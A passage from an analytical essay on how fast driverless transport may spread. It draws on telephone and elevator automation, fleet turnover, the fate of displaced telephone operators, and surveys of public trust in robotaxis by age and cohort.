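AT&T's difficulty with connected tasks has close parallels in transport. Removing a metro driver affects the platforms, doors, signals, rescue plans and control room. London's plan to keep an employee on every driverless train had the same weakness as automatic switching with manual billing. Paris did better on Line 1, where it changed the trains, platforms and controls in one project. The rule about warning triangles can also delay driverless trucks, even if they drive well.

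On the roads, automation also started in large markets, where a busy city lets one remote helper serve many cars. Elevators and telephone exchanges didn't always follow this pattern. Push-button elevators came to private houses and apartment buildings long before busy offices, and some of the first buyers of Strowger's switch were small independent telephone companies, especially in rural areas where it was difficult to staff an exchange around the clock. In both cases an attendant had little to do on a quiet night, so the owner was paying mostly for someone to be there. Automation can therefore start where people are overloaded or where they are idle, and a forecast based only on market size would miss the places where they are idle.

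AT&T's sales forecasts were too high. Noll thought that once a company's top managers had committed to a product, its market research would include only good news. UITP's forecast for driverless metros was also too high. Forecasts from companies that have already invested in a technology should be discounted somewhat, even when the technology works.

Telephone exchanges may be a poor guide to how far automation in transport will eventually spread. AT&T wanted a single national network and eventually automated telephone service even on an island of about 2,000 people. No company has the same reason to run driverless taxis on every country road, and a road with little traffic may never bring in enough money to cover mapping it and keeping staff nearby. Some partial adoption in transport could therefore be permanent.

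## What changes from one generation to the next?

People who say that driverless transport will take a generation may mean a generation of vehicles, workers or passengers. Old vehicles wear out and their owners replace them. Drivers retire, and employers hire fewer new ones. Older passengers, who are used to having a driver, eventually die, and people who grew up without one take their place. These changes happen at very different speeds, and the change in passengers probably matters least.

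### How long the old machines last

Elevator machinery and airliners last roughly 20 to 30 years, and metro trains roughly 30 to 40. American cars are 12 years old on average, according to Autobody News, which would imply a life of 24 years if sales were steady and every car lasted equally long. The average life is somewhat shorter because some cars crash early and others survive for decades.

Stock turnover, the replacement of old equipment by new as it wears out, therefore limits how fast a fleet can change. Suppose vehicles last exactly 20 years and owners replace one-twentieth of them each year. The driverless share of new vehicles rises steadily from zero to 100% over 20 years and then stays there. For the first 20 years, the driverless share of the whole fleet after $t$ years is

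$$\frac{1}{20}\int_0^t \frac{s}{20}\,ds = \frac{t^2}{800},$$

and for the next 20 it is

$$1 - \frac{(40-t)^2}{800}.$$

| Year | Driverless share of new vehicles | Driverless share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

At year 30, half the fleet dates from after year 20 and is entirely driverless. The other half dates from years 10 to 20, when an average of 75% of new vehicles were driverless, so 87.5% of the whole fleet is driverless. Vehicles that need a driver stay on the road for up to 20 years after their sales end.

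Car safety features have spread more slowly than this. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, tracks them using American vehicle registrations in *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). "Available" in the table means the feature was standard or optional on a given model.

| Feature | First model year | Available, 2023 | Estimated fitted, 2023 | Predicted to reach 95% |
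|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | – | 2034 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 36% | 28% | 2045 |
| The same, with pedestrian detection | 2011 | 26% | 21% | 2046 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 12% | 5% | After 2050 |

The imaginary fleet reaches 95% in just under 34 years. Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is forecast to take about 39, even though federal rules have required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. Twelve years after that requirement, a fifth of the vehicles on the road were still models without it. The institute's earlier estimate for stability control, reported by Automotive Fleet, was 34 years, about five years shorter than the current one.

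Emergency braking with pedestrian detection arrived five years after the basic kind, but the institute expects it to reach 95% only one year after the basic kind does. By 2023 nearly every new model that had one as standard also had the other, so from then on the date when each reaches 95% depends mainly on how fast people scrap old cars. If driverless cars follow the same pattern, the date when they reach that share will depend more on when manufacturers stop selling cars that need a driver than on when the first driverless car was sold.

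Lane centring, the feature in the table closest to self-driving, was fitted to fewer than half of the vehicles for which it was available, evidently because many buyers didn't want to pay for it.

Stock turnover constrains robotaxis less than private cars. A robotaxi that covers 150 miles a day drives about 55,000 miles a year, four or five times as far as an ordinary American car, so it should wear out and be replaced by a newer design much sooner. Robotaxis can also make up a larger share of traffic than of registrations, although they drive many of those miles empty.

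### Retirement and reduced hiring

An employer can also shrink a workforce through attrition, as the American railroads did with their diesel firemen. If a fraction $q$ of the workers leaves each year, the share remaining after $t$ years is

$$(1-q)^t.$$

This is slow on a railway, where few people leave each year, but it could be quick at a telephone company. AT&T's internal memos reported operator turnover of up to 40% a year. At that rate, only 22% of operators would remain after three years.

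Preparing an exchange for dial service took two or three years, so a company with that much turnover could in principle have shed 70% of its operators through attrition alone. But the exchange still needed people at the switchboard until the day dial service began. To avoid dismissals, the company would have had to fill its vacancies with people who knew the job was temporary.

Attrition protects workers from automation only to the extent that they leave the occupation, so high turnover at one firm can be misleading. A truck driver who quits often goes to drive for another company, and is still looking for driving work when trucks drive themselves.

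Stopping recruitment early has its own risk. If a haulage company expects driverless trucks in five years and stops training drivers, it will be short of drivers if the trucks take fifteen. Forecasts for driverless metros were too optimistic, so forecasts for trucks could well be too.

### What happened to the telephone operators

AT&T's automation eliminated one of the most common jobs for young American women. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), Feigenbaum and Gross studied the effects on existing telephone operators and, separately, on women who came of working age later. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. Cities that small usually switched all at once, which makes before-and-after comparisons fairly clean.

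Among later cohorts, a comparison of successive censuses found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% in cities that had switched, relative to similar cities that had not. These jobs made up only about 2% of the group's employment at any one time, but because women held them only briefly, the change may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of the most affected cohorts.

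Overall employment among young women did not fall. More of them became secretaries and typists or worked in restaurants, and newspapers in the converted cities carried more advertisements for these jobs. Women did not marry or have children earlier as a substitute for work. In a shorter account, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross report that women aged 19 to 22 found work at similar pay, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paying jobs. Young women also had more trouble in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand for workers.

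Following the existing operators was much harder, because most women changed their surname when they married and a census shows only the new one. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had linked many of the women's records. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They matched most of them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

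Operators whose city switched to dial service were less likely to be operators ten years later. Some found other work in the telephone industry or ran private switchboards for companies. Others, especially older women, stopped working. Those who kept working were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The average effect was modest, partly because many young women of the time would have left paid work anyway.

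The actual losses may have been larger than that average. The linked sample includes only about 17% of the operators in those cities, and it relies on family trees, which people mostly build for their own ancestors. Women who never had children may therefore be harder to find in it, and they were probably the most likely to have made a career as operators. Feigenbaum and Gross reweighted the sample to make it more representative, and found that the chance of tracing a woman did not depend on whether her city had switched.

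For transport, the study's findings are encouraging for people who have not yet chosen a job but discouraging for those already working in the industry. A 55-year-old truck driver is in a position closer to that of an older telephone operator than to that of a girl leaving school in 1930. The results also do not guarantee that other work will appear for the next cohort, because clerical employment was already growing quickly when AT&T bought its switches.

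### Trust, age and a first ride

In surveys, people's views of driverless cars differ greatly depending on whether they have ridden in one. Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, found that 83% of robotaxi riders thought better of automated vehicles after a ride, as reported in Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Among people who had never ridden in one, 61% were uncomfortable with having no human driver.

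Other surveys that compare the two groups directly include Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), a survey from the University of Texas at Austin, and a study of robotaxi passengers by the market research company JD Power (2024).

| Survey | Measure | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 adults | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
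| University of Texas at Austin, 8,567 people | Comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident about riding | 76% | 20% |

These gaps overstate the effect of a ride, because people choose whether to take one. ITS Digest describes the riders in JD Power's first robotaxi study, in 2023, as "new-tech adopters", who presumably trusted the cars more to begin with. Cox's question comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, but it relies on people remembering what they used to think. A better test would be to offer free rides by lottery and survey both winners and losers before and after the rides.

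Seeing robotaxis on the street may raise confidence in them a little. JD Power found 34% confidence among people who had not ridden in one but lived in a city with them, compared with 20% in the general population. But residents of those cities may already have been more trusting. Between February and May 2026, the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. Most remained sceptical, and only 5% had recently used such a service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

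So few Americans have ridden in a driverless car that the effect hardly shows in national figures. Suppose the whole 35-point gap in Pew's survey came from riding. Raising the share of riders from 5% to 20% would then increase the share of very comfortable people by only

$$0.15 \times 35 \approx 5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

JD Power's national index of confidence in self-driving vehicles has barely moved. It was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and April 2026, when the company surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners for *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps Persist* (2026). The share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% between 2024 and 2026, so knowing what a driverless car is does not seem to make people trust it.

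Younger people are less opposed to self-driving cars. The polling company Morning Consult (2026) found that 68% of baby boomers but only 29% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were not at all comfortable riding in one. Pew reports discomfort in all age groups, which is compatible with this finding because a young person may be willing to consider a ride without being comfortable about it. The gap was similar in Britain in August 2020, when YouGov asked 1,947 adults about driverless cars on motorways. Attwood's *Survey finds majority of UK drivers not ready for driverless cars* reports that 19% of those aged 18 to 24 and 50% of those aged 65 and over were not comfortable at all.

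### Age, cohort and period

A person who is 25 in 2026 was born in about 2001, so if she trusts driverless cars more than her grandfather does, one survey cannot show whether the reason is her age or her cohort. If it is her age, she may become as wary as he is as she gets older. If it is her cohort, she will keep her opinion, and the population will become more trusting as her cohort replaces his.

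Repeating the survey brings in a third influence, the period, meaning events that affect everyone between one survey and the next. Let $A$ be a person's age, $C$ her year of birth and $P$ the year of the survey. Suppose trust changes by $a$, $c$ and $p$ for each additional year of these. Because $P = A + C$,

$$aA + cC + pP = (a+p)A + (c+p)C.$$

A researcher can estimate only the two sums, $a+p$ and $c+p$, from the data. However many surveys she has, she can't separate the three steady trends without an assumption from outside the data.

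Sudden changes are easier to interpret. People age only a few months between two surveys in the same year, so a large jump in one generation's answers must come from events or from chance differences in who was sampled.

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has recorded several sudden drops in fear of self-driving cars. In early 2017, 78% of people were afraid to ride in one, the same as a year before (Fortune, 2017). By the end of that year, fear had fallen from 73% to 49% among millennials and from 85% to 68% among baby boomers (Fortune, 2018), even though hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car by then.

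AAA repeated its survey in April 2018, weeks after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Millennials had seemed the generation most at ease with the technology, but their fear of it had risen 15 points to 64%, the largest increase of any generation (Fortune, 2018). If each survey included about 300 millennials, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 8 points.

Later results appear in Cars.com's *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, in Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and on a page from AAA itself:

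| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

Accidents don't explain every change in public fear of self-driving cars. AAA published its 2023 figure in March, seven months before Cruise's crash in San Francisco, and fear was slightly lower in the survey after the crash. Perhaps the public was already used to the idea that these cars sometimes hurt people, or perhaps the crash received less national attention than the death in Tempe.

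### Does growing up with a technology settle the matter?

Even if the age gap were entirely a matter of cohort, replacing one generation with another would change opinion slowly. Adults live for about 60 years after they turn 18, so roughly one-sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year. Using Morning Consult's figures for the oldest and youngest adults, the share who are not at all comfortable would fall by about

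$$\frac{68 - 29}{60} \approx 0.65 \text{ percentage points a year},$$

or 6.5 points in a decade. Millennials' fear moved more than twice as far in a few months of 2018.

The surveys that span several years don't show even this slow improvement. Mary Page James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup's results from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share willing to own or lease one stayed at 19%, and the share who thought them the safest option fell from 18% to 13%. In Britain, 69% of adults were uncomfortable with driverless cars on motorways in 2020. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* cites a YouGov survey, reported in November 2026, in which 73% were uncomfortable about riding in one. The two British questions differed,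 so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign of a more accepting generation taking over.

Britain also offers little evidence that growing up with automation makes people comfortable with it. The law firm Kennedys found that only 31% of people there were comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains, although London's Victoria line has run automatically between stations since 1968. Many Britons never use the line, and those who do can see a driver in the cab. Living with automation may change people's minds only if they notice it.

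When people accepted automation, they often did so too quickly for generational change to explain it. In a small American city, the switch to dial telephones took a few minutes, and grandparents and teenagers had to start dialling on the same day. They had no alternative, so using dial telephones doesn't prove that they liked them. Robotaxi passengers do have alternatives, and Waymo's paid service in California still grew to more than a million rides a month in about three years. Elevator passengers rode without operators in apartment houses during the same years that they were uneasy about doing so in offices.

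Acceptance by people other than riders also matters. JD Power found that only 16% of Americans were comfortable sharing the road with driverless articulated trucks. A rider can choose an ordinary taxi instead of a robotaxi, but other drivers can't opt out of sharing the road with these trucks. In the YouGov survey, more than 60% of Britons expected driverless vehicles to be bad for jobs, a larger concern than safety. People who have grown up with robotaxis could still hold that view, especially if a parent worked as a taxi driver.

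Growing older may even make people more open to automated vehicles. In JD Power's survey, people who saw some value in the vehicles most often chose retirement as the stage of life when the vehicles would be most useful. A man who distrusts driverless cars at 60 may feel differently at 80 if he can no longer see well enough to drive and would otherwise have to stay at home.
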